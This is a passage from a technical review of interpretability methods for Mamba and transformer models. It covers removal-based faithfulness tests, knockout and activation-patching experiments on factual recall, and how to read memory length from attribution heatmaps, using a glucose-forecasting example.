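| Gradient-weighted | Mamba, recurrence only | 16.6 | 39.6 | 54.2 |
| Gradient-weighted | Mamba, full block | 11.4 | 51.3 | 62.5 |
| Gradient-weighted | Transformer | 15.4 | 48.1 | 60.6 |

The improvement from the recurrence-only map to the full-block map is the best-supported result here, because the model and the test stay the same and only the formula changes. The improvement appears on both curves with all three methods. It is better evidence for the fuller formula than the overlap scores discussed earlier.

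The two curves can also rank methods differently. For the recurrence-only maps, the gradient-weighted method was better than rollout at finding the pixels the model needed most, which is tested by removing the most relevant pixels first. Rollout was better at finding pixels the model could do without, which is tested by removing the least relevant first. Subtracting one area from the other obscures this difference, because the results are almost equal (23.0 and 23.1). The second test is the relevant one for a clinician who wants to know which entries could be left out of a record.

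Zimerman and colleagues also tested language models on ARC-E, a set of science questions. The caption of their results table reverses the scoring directions, which would make the new full-block map look worse on every count. It gives lower as better for the activation score and higher as better for the pruning score, but the arrow beside the activation score, the bold type and the discussion in the text indicate the opposite, as do the definitions of the tests. An activation test starts from an empty input and restores the most relevant words first, so with a good map the prediction should recover quickly and the score should be high. A pruning test removes the least relevant words first and measures the resulting error, so a good map should score low. The full-block map improved the activation score from 0.915 to 0.934 on the smaller model and from 0.918 to 0.939 on the larger one. It reduced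 the pruning error from 1.765 to 1.588 on the smaller model and from 1.239 to 1.082 on the larger one.

### Why scores for different models are not comparable

In the ImageNet table, every full-block Mamba map scores better than the transformer map made with the same method. A removal score depends on the model as well as on the map, so this result alone doesn't show that Mamba is easier to explain.

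Equally faithful maps can get very different scores when they are tested by removing inputs. Suppose two classifiers each receive ten patches of an image, and both have perfect maps. The first classifier depends on a single patch, and the second adds up equal evidence from all ten. For the first, removing the top patch first takes the output from 1 to 0 immediately, while removing it last leaves the output at 1 until the final step. The difference between the areas under these two curves is 0.9, the highest possible score. For the second, the output falls along the same straight line in any order, so the difference is 0, which is no better than chance.

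A model that is easily confused by masked patches also loses accuracy quickly in any masking order, which lowers both curves. This sensitivity cannot fully explain the ImageNet results, since Mamba's first curve was lower than the transformer's and its second was higher. But a Mamba that relied on a smaller part of each image would produce the same pattern, even if its maps were no more faithful. Masking patches in random order for each model would show the effect of sensitivity. It is harder to tell whether Mamba has better maps or just relies on a smaller part of each image. That would require at least a second explanation method, such as occlusion, applied in the same way to both models.

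Scores based on logits also depend on how large the logits are. If we multiply all of a model's logits by two, its predicted classes do not change, but its removal score doubles. MambaLRP's rise from 3.906 to 7.083 between the smallest and largest models on Medical BIOS may therefore reflect larger logits rather than better explanations. Scores in that table can be compared down a column, where the model is the same, but not along a row.

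Comparing scores across papers requires the same caution. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues and Zimerman and colleagues both tested a small Vision Mamba on ImageNet, but one group measured logits and the other accuracy, so a score of 4.715 from one paper cannot be ranked against a score of 51.3 from the other.

Results on clinical models are another reason to test each model separately. Yeo and colleagues compared explanation methods, including attention weights, on five models of intensive-care records, one of them a hybrid of Mamba and transformer layers. The records covered 48 hours and more than 130 variables, and the models predicted death in hospital, readmission within 30 days or a stay of over seven days. Each method selected the same share of events. They then measured how much the prediction changed when the selected events were removed (comprehensiveness) and when only those events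 were kept (sufficiency). Their own method had the highest summary score for comprehensiveness on four of the five models, so the best-scoring method depended on the model even within one study and one kind of data.

### A method that leads one test and fails another

MambaLRP had the best removal scores, but its AUC on copying was 0.40, below the 0.5 expected from a random map. These results do not directly contradict each other, because the removal tests used pretrained models fine-tuned to classify text, while the copying test used small models trained from scratch. The two tests also favour different maps.

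A map does well in a removal test if the output depends on the inputs the map ranks highest, whatever their role. In copying, the character just written is one of these inputs, because the model may need it to track its position in the string. MambaLRP tends to rank such tokens highly. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues observed that when a model had to find a number hidden in a long text, the method usually ranked the token just before the output first and the actual evidence second. Under the copying test's answer key, ranking that token first counts as an error.

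This explanation is not enough on its own. If a row has three correct cells and 47 others, and the map ranks one wrong cell first and the three correct ones next, average precision falls from 1 to 0.64, but the AUC falls only to 0.98. An AUC of 0.40 requires the average correct cell to rank below most of the incorrect ones.

Negative scores may be part of the reason. A source character that strongly lowers the output score gets a large negative MambaLRP score, which puts it at the bottom of the ranking. The recall figures are consistent with this. MambaLRP placed 20% of the correct cells among its highest scores, almost as many as the hidden attention map's 22%. If K equals the number of correct cells, the remaining correct cells outranked only about a quarter of the incorrect ones, which is much worse than chance. Ranking the cells by absolute value would show whether signs are responsible.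 However, the hidden attention map also has negative entries and did not have the same problem.

The maps also differ in scope. MambaLRP traces an output back through the whole network, whereas the answer key describes a pattern in one selected layer. In translation, where a whole-model map can also be useful, MambaLRP's error rate on GoldAlign was close to LATIM's. The copying result therefore does not show that MambaLRP is generally unable to find the right source position, but it does show that good removal scores on classifiers cannot be taken as evidence that a method will find the right position in another task.

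Removal tests have their own bias. In the image experiments, Rezaei Jafari and colleagues replaced pixels with zero, the average colour after the usual rescaling. Gradient times input, on which MambaLRP is built, always gives a zero input a score of zero, so the method and the test both treat a zero pixel as missing. LATIM has a similar advantage in the copying test, because its maps and the answer key both describe connections between positions in a layer. The most informative experiment would apply both tests to the same copying model, by replacing source characters in the order given by each method and checking which copied characters change.

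### Object outlines, human gaze and clinical judgement

Some researchers compare a map with what people consider important. The overlap scores in the ImageNet table do this by measuring how well a map covers the object. They can improve by very different amounts from the removal scores, which measure faithfulness. Replacing the recurrence-only raw map with the full-block one raised the second removal score from 34.0 to 47.7, but raised the overlap by only about two points. Adding gradient weights to the full-block map raised the overlap from 47.3 to 62.5, but raised the same removal score only from 47.7 to 51.3.

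A faithful map should sometimes highlight something other than the object. In one ImageNet picture, MambaLRP highlighted a watermark in Chinese that appeared to influence the prediction. Scoring the map against an outline of the object would count those pixels as errors, although they may be the most useful part of the map for someone checking the classifier.

Stefani, Parpaiola and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Human and Model Attention*, used eye tracking as the standard for maps from convolutional networks, vision transformers and Vision Mamba. They compared the maps with recordings of where people looked in bird photographs, chest X-rays and pictures of faces showing emotions. None of the models saw the gaze data in training. The researchers rescaled each map and gaze recording to positive values that summed to one, then measured how similar they were.

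Mamba's maps agreed well with human gaze on the medical images. On natural images, they covered nearly the same areas as the gaze recordings but had almost no linear correlation with them. Both can be true if, for example, people divide their gaze among four regions in the proportions 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and a map gives the same regions 0.2, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.2. The Jensen–Shannon divergence, which runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap, is then only 0.04, but the correlation is 0. The same map could therefore look nearly human or unrelated to human vision, depending on which measure a paper reports.

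Stefani and colleagues treat human gaze as ground truth, but agreement with gaze measures only how plausible a map is to people. A radiologist and a classifier can reach the same diagnosis from different parts of an X-ray, and a map that matched the radiologist's gaze would then misrepresent the classifier. The study also used a different explanation method for each architecture, including MambaLRP for Mamba, so the differences it found between architectures may come from the methods. Its version of MambaLRP may differ from the original, because Stefani and colleagues describe the method as giving no relevance to the output gate, while the original gives it half.

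Besides their removal tests, Yeo and colleagues check whether the top-ranked entries match severe organ problems according to SOFA, a standard clinical severity score. They report this separately, as plausibility. A forecaster's developer could do the same with meals and insulin. Disagreement with clinicians would then be a reason to investigate the model as well as the map.

### A minimum set of checks

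Four checks are practical to run on most models, and they detect different faults. They combine the evidence above with controls based on how the maps work, and are a starting point rather than an accepted standard.

**A planted signal** tests whether the method can find a known position in this kind of model. For the glucose forecaster, we could take overnight records without meals, insert a carbohydrate entry at a random time in the last three hours, and make the target glucose depend on it. We would then train the same architecture on these records and, before checking the map, confirm that the model uses the entry by showing that removing it worsens the forecast. With 37 readings, a random map would place the planted entry among its top three 8% of the time. A second version should include an entry whose only effect is to cancel an earlier one, like the token that erases the state in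 the three-token example. We expect methods with frozen coefficients to miss this entry, so the test should come before any conclusions about a patient. Because training on planted signals produces a new model, success supports the method but does not validate any particular map of the forecaster in use.

**A random ranking** shows how much damage removing inputs does regardless of the map. Its score varies by luck, so the test should be repeated with perhaps 20 random orders to show the spread. A glucose forecaster also needs a second control that removes the most recent readings first. Recent glucose is usually the best predictor of near-future glucose, so a map that always highlighted the last few readings would easily beat a random ranking while revealing nothing about the individual record. A map must also beat the recency order before it can be credited with more than picking out recent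 readings.

**Randomising the weights** tests whether the map depends on what the model has learned. We replace the trained parameters with random ones, recompute the map for the same input, and measure how similarly the two maps rank the past inputs. We should subtract the distance baseline before comparing them, because decay alone can make the rankings similar. If the maps still look alike, the pattern comes from the architecture or the input.

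The result of a randomisation test depends on which weights we randomise. The hidden attention map of layer 4 depends only on the parameters of layers 1 to 4, so randomising the rest of the model leaves it unchanged, even though the forecast becomes useless. This doesn't indicate a bug, because the map describes only that layer's coefficients. A gradient or relevance map is computed starting from the output, so it should change even if we randomise only the last layer.

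**Testing with two replacement values** shows whether a removal result depends on how inputs are removed. For glucose, one run could use the patient's nearest recorded value, as Yeo and colleagues prefer, and the other the average reading at the same time of day. For carbohydrate, zero is a natural choice, and a typical meal is the alternative. The two runs will give different scores, which is fine as long as the order of the methods and the advantage over the random and recency rankings are the same in both. MambaLIFT's lead over MambaLRP, for instance, disappeared when the test used blurred pixels. When results differ like this, both should be reported with the replacement used for each.

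## Cutting connections inside the model

A knockout keeps the input but sets the connection between two positions inside the model to zero, then measures how the output changes. This tests one route at a time, so it can show which layers and positions carried the input's information to the output. Removing the input shows only whether the output depends on it.

### Knockout in a transformer

In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) used knockout, which cuts attention connections, to study how language models recall facts. Given "Beats Music is owned by", a model should predict "Apple". Only attention moves information between positions in a transformer, so whatever the model uses about "Beats Music" must reach the last token, "by", through attention. The researchers cut a connection by setting its score to minus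 infinity before the softmax in every head of a layer, which makes the attention weight zero.

Geva and colleagues tested each model on about 1,200 facts that it had predicted correctly. Cutting the connection from the subject ("Beats Music") to the last token lowered the probability of the answer by up to 60%, with the largest effect in the middle and upper layers. Cutting the connection from the other words, which express the relation, lowered it by 35 to 45%, in earlier layers. They conclude that the last token receives information about the relation first and about the subject afterwards.

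Each cut covered a window of neighbouring layers, nine of GPT-2's 48 and five of GPT-J's 28. A cut in a single layer would miss information that had already passed between the two positions in an earlier layer. Cutting several layers at once reduces this problem but does not remove it.

A heatmap shows the weight of a connection but not whether the prediction depends on it. Cutting the connection, called a knockout, tests this. In a transformer, a knockout also changes the other weights in the row. If the weights are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, cutting the first raises the others to 0.75 and 0.25, because softmax makes the weights sum to one. Part of the measured effect may come from these increases.

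### The same cut in Mamba

In *Mamba Knockout for Unraveling Factual Information Flow*, Endy, Grosbard and colleagues applied the method to Mamba by setting entry $(i, j)$ of the hidden attention map to zero. In the three-token example, the last row is (0.045, 0, 0.1). Cutting the connection from token 1 to position 3 changes the row to (0, 0, 0.1) and lowers the output from 0.145 to 0.1. The other entries stay the same because there is no softmax to rescale them.

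Mamba's usual code never computes the matrix entries $\alpha_{ij}$. To cut the connection from token $j$ to position $i$, researchers can build the whole matrix and set $\alpha_{ij}$ to zero, as Endy and colleagues did for Mamba-2. Subtracting $\alpha_{ij}x_j$ from the layer's output at position $i$ has the same effect. Either way, token $j$ stays in the state and can still affect the outputs at positions after $i$.

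The cut uses frozen coefficients within the layer, so it misses a reset like that of token 2, whose own entry is already zero.

### How the convolution gets around the cut

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba*, Sharma, Atkinson and Bau (2024) subtracted single connections between tokens in Mamba-2.8b and found that the later position often still received information from the earlier token. They attribute this to the short convolution before the recurrence. The convolution spans four positions, so the vectors at the three positions after the earlier token also contain some of its information, which the recurrence then carries to the later position.

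The leak appears in the earlier three-token example, in the version with a convolution. The convolution averages each position with the one before it, and token 2 contributes 0.05 of the output of 0.123. All of that 0.05 passes through position 3, so cutting the connection from position 2 removes none of it.

Sharma and colleagues considered subtracting the copies too, but the SiLU activation after the convolution makes each token's share hard to calculate. Setting an entry of Zimerman and colleagues' full-block map to zero might solve this, because that map already includes the part that passes through neighbouring positions. Neither knockout study tests this, and the removed token would still influence the scaling factor.

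Other experiments confirm that models use the information the convolution moves. *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* (Ensign and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) tested a 370-million-parameter Mamba on short texts that introduce three friends, such as Isaac, Lucas and Lauren, and end with "Lauren and Isaac gave a necklace to". The model has to name the third friend, Lucas. In layer 39, the convolution shifted each name one position forward. When the researchers altered the recurrence's input at the position after a name, subtracting the average vector for that name and adding the average for another, the answer changed to the new name more than 95% of the time. So in that layer, cutting the connection from the name's own position would probably do little, and the bright column in a map of the recurrence would be at the comma or word after the name.

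In *Mechanistic evaluation of Transformers and state space models*, Arora, Rathi and colleagues (2025) trained small models on associative recall. Each model reads pairs such as "A 2 C 3 F 9 D 1" and then "C", and has to answer "3". Mamba failed to learn the task without its convolution, or with one that covered only the current position, but learned it when the convolution also covered the previous position. Leakage of information between positions through the convolution is therefore part of how Mamba works, and a knockout that ignores it can miss the main route that information takes.

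### Blocking a token from every later position

Sharma and colleagues could not isolate one connection, so they blocked a token from all later positions at once by replacing its vector, just before the convolution, with an average over 10,000 tokens of Wikipedia text. This removes the copies as well as the original. It also changes the coefficients the layer computes from that vector, so unlike the direct cut, it can detect a token that matters because it erases others.

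They applied the block in windows of ten layers to 700 facts from six relations, such as the sport an athlete plays or the city where a company is headquartered. Blocking the words outside the subject lowered the probability of the correct answer by up to 50% in the early-middle layers. Blocking the subject lowered it in the early layers, where the model probably combines the pieces of a name, and again in layers 43 to 48. Blocking only the last token of the subject had a clear effect around layers 20 and 21.

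Blocking the 9:00 position is imprecise because it changes what every position from 9:05 to noon receives. A lower forecast therefore does not show that information about breakfast reached the noon position directly. For the same reason, Sharma and colleagues make no strong claim about the role of the last token.

### Direct cuts in nine-layer windows

Endy and colleagues argue that the direct cut works well enough, because it reproduces the effects known from transformers. They used 672 facts that all the models in their main comparison answered correctly, so differences between models could not come from different questions. They cut four sources of information from the last token, in windows of nine layers:

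| Source cut from the last token | GPT-2 | Mamba-1 and Falcon-Mamba | Mamba-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Probability falls, most in late-intermediate layers | Same | Same |
| Relation | Falls, most in very early layers | Falls in later layers, then rises | Falls in later layers, then rises |
| First token | Falls | Little effect | Little effect |
| Last token itself | Little effect | Falls, then rises to nearly 1 in the last layers | Little effect |

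The subject result held in every model tested, including several sizes of each and two additional transformer families, Llama 3 and Mistral. Endy and colleagues place the sensitive band at roughly 70% of the network's depth. This agrees with the late subject effect that Sharma and colleagues found with a different intervention, between 67% and 75% of the way through Mamba-2.8b's 64 layers.

This does not show that the direct cut removes everything. Sharma and colleagues don't report how often the model could still refer to the removed token, and "often" is compatible with a large average drop in probability. Cutting a whole subject also stops more leakage than cutting one token, because it removes the copies of "Beats" at the position of "Music". But "Music" can still leak into the next three positions, which are "is", "owned" and "by" if each word is one token. The subject cut therefore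 probably understates the subject's importance, while the cuts to the relation and to the last token may remove some information about the subject. So a drop after a direct cut is good evidence that a connection matters, but no drop is only weak evidence that it doesn't. Cutting the three positions after the subject as well would show how much had leaked.

The two studies differ on which layers matter most for the relation, but both findings can be true of the same model. Sharma and colleagues found its strongest effect in early-middle layers, as in GPT models, whereas Endy and colleagues found that Mamba depends on it in late layers and GPT-2 in early ones. If "is" and "owned" first exchange information, blocking them from all later positions does damage in early layers, even though the last token reads the result only in a later layer.

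Nearly all the transformers depended on the first token and Mamba did not, but this difference may come partly from how the cut affects each model. A transformer's first token is often an attention sink. If a head gives it 80% of the weight, cutting it multiplies every other weight by five, and that increase may itself hurt the prediction. The same cut in Mamba leaves the other coefficients unchanged. Setting the first token's value vector to zero while keeping its weight would make the two interventions more alike.

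This cut removes only the first token's direct connection to the last position, so the result doesn't show that Mamba can do without that token. Jiang and Zhang destroyed retrieval by silencing the units that respond to it.

A nine-layer window covers 37.5% of the depth of the 130-million-parameter Mamba, so a window that starts halfway through the model ends near 88%. Endy and colleagues repeated the tests with windows of one to 15 layers. Larger windows produced stronger, smoother effects, but the critical region for the subject stayed in the same place. GPT-2's dependence on the first token was barely visible when they cut only one layer. The location of the subject effect is therefore fairly secure, but the size of any drop has to be interpreted together with the window size. Widening the window also does not stop information from leaking through the convolution, because the leak happens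 inside each layer.

### Which channels carry the subject

Endy and colleagues also cut connections in only some channels. They ranked the channels by learned decay and compared the slowest-decaying third with the fastest-decaying third. Cutting the connection from the subject to the last token in only the slowest third had almost the same effect as cutting it in every channel. Cutting it in only the fastest third had little or no effect.

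Decay partly explains this, because a fast channel retains so little of a distant token that there is almost nothing to cut. The experiment also shows that the coefficients in slow channels affect the answer, which their size alone could not show. Cutting the relation, the first token or the last token instead had similar effects in the slow and fast thirds of the channels. This makes sense for the relation and the last token, which are close enough for fast channels to retain.

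The ranking uses only the decay rates fixed in training, not the step sizes, so a channel that ranks as slow can still lose its contents after one large step. Endy and colleagues describe this analysis as correlational. It suggests that a heatmap averaged over all channels can hide a distant connection, because many of those channels could not have carried it.

### A cut that makes the model almost certain

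The strangest result came from cutting the last token's connection to itself. When Endy and colleagues did this in the final layers of Mamba-1 or Falcon-Mamba, the probability of the correct answer rose to nearly 1, however low it had been before. In Mamba-1 they traced the rise to the last layer alone, but they do not explain why it happens.

The result may be due to the choice of facts. The models had answered all 672 correctly, so the correct token already had the highest score, and any intervention that widens the gaps between scores will push its probability towards 1. For example, scores of 5, 4 and 3 give the top token a probability of 67%, and making the gaps five times as large raises it to 99%, with no new information about the fact. If this explains the result, it does not show that the last token normally suppresses the right answer, or that Mamba would recall facts better without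 the connection. Nobody appears to have tested this explanation. One test would be to make the same cut on facts that the model gets wrong. If the cut only widens the gaps, the model should become nearly certain of its wrong answers.

Zeroing a connection can give the rest of the network a vector unlike any produced in training, and the network's response may reveal little about how it normally works. Endy and colleagues acknowledge that any change in probability could be an artefact of the cut. They argue that the effects probably reflect specific missing information because they appear in particular layers. This argument is reasonable for the subject, where the drop in probability recurs in many models, but the rise in probability to 1 is just as localised.

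*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) shows that the problem is common. It finds that three other kinds of intervention produce vectors that differ from natural ones by more than natural ones differ from each other. High accuracy after an intervention did not rule this out. According to the review of earlier work in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026), such divergence is sometimes harmless, so what matters is whether it caused the result.

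One control is to remove a different connection in the same layer whose contribution is about the same size. If this changes the forecast as much as cutting the breakfast connection does, the effect is not specific to breakfast. Recording the ranking of the answers as well as the probability also helps, because sharpening changes the probability but not the ranking.

### Replacing a state instead of removing a connection

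Activation patching avoids zeros by copying values from another input. The model processes two inputs, and the researchers insert part of its computation on the first, the donor, into its computation on the second, the recipient. The indirect effect is the share of the difference that the copied part restores:

$$\mathrm{IE} = \frac{p_{\text{patched}} - p_{\text{recipient}}}{p_{\text{donor}} - p_{\text{recipient}}}$$

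Suppose a glucose model forecasts 180 mg/dL after a large breakfast and 140 after a small one. If copying one layer's 10:00 state from the large-breakfast record into the small-breakfast record raises the forecast from 140 to 170, the indirect effect is 30/40, or 0.75.

Sharma and colleagues patched Mamba-2.8b using 400 pairs of facts. For example, they replaced "Michael Jordan" with "Pelé" so that the answer changed from basketball to soccer. Because both prompts are natural text, patching is less likely to produce unusual vectors. Copying a position's whole vector between prompts had a strong effect at the subject's last token until layer 46, and at the prompt's last token after that. This shift occurs in the same layers where blocking the subject did damage.

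Arora and colleagues used patching to compare architectures on associative recall. They corrupted the key ("C" in the example), then restored the original vector at one position between the first and second layers. The table gives the probability of the correct answer for their widest models.

| Model | Original | Key corrupted | Restored at the value | Restored at the final query |
|---|---|---|---|---|
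| Transformer | 100% | 4.8% | 100% | 4.3% |
| Mamba | 90.3% | 4.9% | 5.4% | 90.3% |

After one layer, the transformer has stored the link between key and value at the value's position, while Mamba has already brought the answer to the final position. The models perform almost equally well, but the distant connection that matters is in the transformer's second layer and Mamba's first. A reader who compares their maps at equal depth could easily miss this.

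High recovery from patching close to the output is more a check on the code than a discovery. *Refit the Probe* (2026) copied the final layer's output at the answer position in a 130-million-parameter Mamba and restored 100% of the difference. This had to happen, because nothing after that layer uses information from any other position. Copying one layer earlier still restored about 98% on two artificial tasks. Similarly, if we copy the complete state of every layer of an LSTM at 10:00 and all later readings are identical, the forecast must match that of the run we copied from. In Mamba, copying the recurrent state alone does not copy the complete memory, because the convolution also holds the last few inputs.

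A state usually carries several kinds of information. Two real mornings with different breakfasts probably also differ in insulin and earlier glucose, and copying the 10:00 state transfers all of these differences. *Beyond the Training Horizon* (2026) gives the same warning about state swaps in transformers that apply their layers repeatedly. It also recommends checking that a swap produces the donor's specific result, not just a worse one. In the glucose example, the forecast should move towards 180.

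*A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves, for an idealised model, that patching and removal can also disagree without either being wrong. Suppose a glucose alarm sounds when two channels add up to more than zero, and each currently contributes −0.5. Removing one channel by setting it to zero leaves a total of −0.5, so the alarm stays silent. Patching that channel with +1 from another record raises the total to +0.5, and the alarm sounds. One channel is therefore sufficient to change the decision, although neither is necessary for it.

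Patching works better when a realistic matching input exists, or when the goal is to learn what a state contains. It is also more practical for an LSTM, which has no entry $(i, j)$ to cut. Knockout is better for testing one cell of a heatmap, because copying a whole state does not isolate the connection between two positions. Combining the two means replacing the term $\alpha_{ij}x_j$ with the corresponding term from a matching input instead of with zero. This is as precise as knockout and less likely to produce an unnatural vector, although the convolution can still carry information about input $j$ through nearby positions.

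### Removing whole components from hybrid models

Recent studies of hybrids make much larger cuts. In *Some Attention is All You Need for Retrieval* (2025), switching off attention in RecurrentGemma and Jamba reduced retrieval accuracy to 0%, while keeping only 15% of the attention heads preserved nearly perfect retrieval. These results show that attention is necessary for retrieval in these models. The paper concludes that retrieval depends exclusively on attention, but the experiment cannot rule out a contribution from the recurrent layers, which may prepare the vectors that attention retrieves.

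Removing the recurrent part is hardly more informative, because it can disable the whole model. *Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures* (2026) removed each component in turn from Falcon-H1-0.5B. On MMLU, a test with four options per question, the score fell from 0.568 to 0.224 without the state-space part and to 0.228 without attention. Neither score is better than the 0.25 expected from guessing, so their similarity does not show that the components have similar roles. The difference was clearer on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings to short passages, where the score fell from 0.512 to 0.265 without the state-space part but only to 0.369 without attention.

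These results are a reason not to treat a bright distant cell in the heatmap of a hybrid's state-space layer as evidence of retrieval, since the attention layers may be retrieving the input instead. Testing whether the model relies on the connection that the cell represents would require cutting or patching that connection while leaving the attention layers running.

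## Reading memory length and time lags from a map

Knockout and patching test one connection at a time. Most people who draw a heatmap want to learn something broader, either about the model (how far back its memory reaches) or about the process behind the data (at which delays it has structure). A map of coefficients is not enough by itself to establish either.

### Putting a number on look-back

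A distance profile shows how the weight in a map is spread over distances. Let $s_{ij}$ be the size of the entry for positions $i$ and $j$, either a contribution score or the absolute value of a coefficient. Take $R$ rows that all have at least $L$ earlier positions, turn each row into shares, and average the shares at each distance $d$:

$$P(d) = \frac{1}{R}\sum_{i} \frac{s_{i,i-d}}{\sum_{d'=0}^{L} s_{i,i-d'}}, \qquad \bar d = \sum_{d=0}^{L} d\,P(d)$$

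$P(d)$ is the profile and $\bar d$ is the mean look-back distance. (The distance baseline from the comparison with transformers is the same kind of average, taken over many inputs.) Early rows cover few past positions, so including them would make the memory look shorter than it is.

Suppose the noon row of the glucose forecaster gives 40% of its weight to the noon reading, 30% to the reading before it, 20% to the one before that, and 10% to the breakfast reading, 36 readings back. The mean look-back is $0.3 + 0.4 + 3.6 = 4.3$ readings, or about 22 minutes. The readings four and five steps back have no weight, and the breakfast reading alone accounts for 84% of the mean. If 5% of the weight moved from breakfast to noon, the mean would drop to 2.5 readings. It therefore helps to report the median distance, which is one reading here, and the share of weight beyond a chosen distance, such as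 an hour.

These quantities are hard to judge by eye. For example, suppose a channel has a two-number state and fixed coefficients, and the coefficient at distance $d$ is $0.9 \times 0.5^d + 0.1 \times 0.99^d$. Every cell more than seven readings back is less than a tenth as bright as the diagonal, so the heatmap shows little besides a narrow band. But over a long record, those dim cells hold 78% of the weight, and the mean look-back is 84 readings, or seven hours.

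### How fast the coefficients fade

With a decay factor of 0.99 at every token, a fact's coefficient would fall to 0.004% of its original value after 1,000 tokens. If a selective model computes a very small step size for filler text, so that each factor is 0.9999, the coefficient stays at 90% of its original value. A selective model therefore has no single memory length. Its memory may be much longer on repetitive filler than on dense text, so a profile should come from the kind of material the model will process.

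Pitorro and Treviso report fading on a task from RULER, a set of long-context tests, in which Mamba-2 has to name the three most frequent made-up words in a passage. Even the 1.4-billion-parameter model struggled. In their example, the contribution scores pointed to the right places for the two most frequent words but not for the third. They also observed that the weight on repeated words decays over time, and suggest this may be why the models count badly.

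The arithmetic makes this plausible. In a channel with a decay factor of 0.99, 20 occurrences of a word about 800 tokens back have a combined coefficient of 0.006, while two occurrences of a rarer word about 50 tokens back have 1.21, almost 200 times as much. But a channel with slower decay would not have this problem, and Pitorro and Treviso did not test whether preventing the decay would fix the counting. They also suspect that the model relied more on the words' spelling than on their frequency, which would be a separate cause of error.

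A fading profile in one layer doesn't limit how far back the whole model can remember. If each of 48 layers reached back only ten positions, information could still travel 480 positions, ten per layer. Distance can also become less meaningful with depth if the vectors at different positions align as they do in the idealised Mamba that Nguyen and colleagues analysed.

A truncation test avoids these problems because it measures the output. We restart the model with an empty state a chosen number of steps before the forecast and compare the result with the full run. Repeating this for several starting points gives a curve of error against available history. For a language model, each restart should include the usual opening marker, since Jiang and Zhang found that some Mamba channels respond strongly to the opening token.

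### Faint cells that matter and wide bands that don't

A distant input can decide an answer while contributing very little to its score. Suppose a language model is about to write a year. The recent words add 40 to the scores of both "1971" and "1972", because they make a year likely, and a date thousands of tokens earlier adds 2 to "1972" alone. The date supplies less than 5% of the winning score, so its cell in the heatmap is faint. Yet it changes the two years from equally likely to 88% for "1972" and 12% for "1971". A map of the difference between the two scores would show only the distant date.

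Rezaei Jafari and colleagues found a real case of this kind when they prompted a Mamba model with 130 million parameters to summarise 127 texts from HotpotQA, a question-answering dataset. The texts were up to 8,192 tokens long, and the model generated ten tokens for each summary. For each generated token, they used MambaLRP to find the ten most relevant earlier tokens. Most were among the last few before the output, but others were spread throughout the text. In one summary the model gave 1972 as the release year of an album, and the relevant tokens included earlier dates and evidence for that year.

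The scattered tokens are weaker evidence of long memory than they appear. A list of the top ten always has ten entries, even if the model used only two tokens, and entries chosen by noise would be scattered over the whole text. Noise cannot explain the concentration near the end. The album example is more convincing because the distant tokens were dates, which the model needed. Changing the date in the text and checking whether the generated year changes would show whether the model used that date.

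Rezaei Jafari and colleagues also ran the analysis on two transformers, Llama-2 and Llama-3, using a version of relevance propagation designed for transformers. Of the three models, Llama-2 drew most evenly on the whole context and had the most distant relevant tokens. But its output was nonsense beyond 4,000 tokens, roughly its training length, and the tokens ranked as relevant were mostly line breaks and opening markers. Ranking the models by how far back they look would therefore put Llama-2 first on texts it could not handle.

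Llama-3 used more tokens from the middle distances than Mamba did, and both relied more on the end of the text. Llama-3 had 8 billion parameters, about 60 times as many as Mamba, and was trained differently, so the comparison is weak evidence about the architectures. It does support Rezaei Jafari and colleagues' modest conclusion that both Mamba and transformers can use distant information.

### Finding a hidden number

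Retrieval tests have a known answer at a known distance. In the "needle in a haystack" test, a model must report a passkey hidden among repeated, irrelevant sentences. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues gave this test to a Mamba model with 2.8 billion parameters, placing the passkey at eleven different depths in texts of 512, 1,024 and 2,048 tokens. They checked both the model's answer and whether the passkey's position was among the two most relevant tokens. The most relevant token is usually the one just before the output. By this measure, the model generally drew on the right part of the text.

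One exception shows why it is worth checking where the relevance falls. A text contained the passkey 6300, but it also began with "Pass the key to room 6300". The model correctly produced "300", the second part of the passkey, but the relevance fell on the room number. An accuracy score would count this as successful retrieval, whereas Rezaei Jafari and colleagues conclude that the model used the wrong evidence. They are probably right, but a faulty map would look the same because both places contain the same digits. Changing the room number to 6451 would separate the two explanations. If the model then wrote "451", it was using the room number.

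Pitorro and Treviso made the task harder by including several keys, each with its own number. They tested Mamba-2 models on 1,000 texts of 1,024 tokens. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for four model sizes, measured in parameters.

| Keys in the text | 130M | 370M | 780M | 1.4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two, right one first | 74.3 | 65.4 | 76.9 | 81.7 |
| Two, right one second | 41.2 | 47.3 | 59.1 | 43.6 |
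| Four, right one first | 46.9 | 53.6 | 82.0 | 64.4 |
| Four, right one later | 22.2 | 26.7 | 53.4 | 31.8 |

Every model did better when the right key came first. For the 370-million-parameter model, Pitorro and Treviso report declines of 38% with two keys and 101% with four, but they divide the difference by the lower score. Dividing by the higher score, as is usual, gives declines of 28% and 50%.

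Recency would produce the opposite pattern, because the first key is farthest from the question. A prediction based on a steadily fading distance profile would therefore be wrong. Some scores are also close to guessing. The 370-million-parameter model scored 26.7% when the right key was not the first, while copying one of the four numbers at random would score 25%.

The map for that model fits this behaviour. In one text, the model had to give the number for "itchy-obligation", which was 5661907. It answered 4612365, the number for a different key earlier in the text. LATIM's contribution scores showed that the model did not focus on the right key, and Pitorro and Treviso report that it consistently focused on the first key.

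Here the map and the behaviour together are stronger evidence than either alone. The accuracy figures show that order matters, but they would look the same if the model had found the second key and then lost its digits. The map shows weight on the first key, but that weight might not have affected the answer. Together, they point to the model reading the wrong key and copying its number, and the wrong answer in the example is exactly that number. The two kinds of evidence also have different weaknesses, since LATIM depends on frozen coefficients and an approximation for SiLU, while the accuracy figures depend on neither.

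The agreement could be tested more closely. The accuracy table counts only right answers, so it doesn't show how many wrong answers gave the first key's number. It would also help to know whether the model's wrong answers come from the texts in which the first key gets the most weight. Swapping the two keys within a text, and changing nothing else, would show whether the focus stays on the first position or moves with a particular key.

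### Lags in a glucose forecaster

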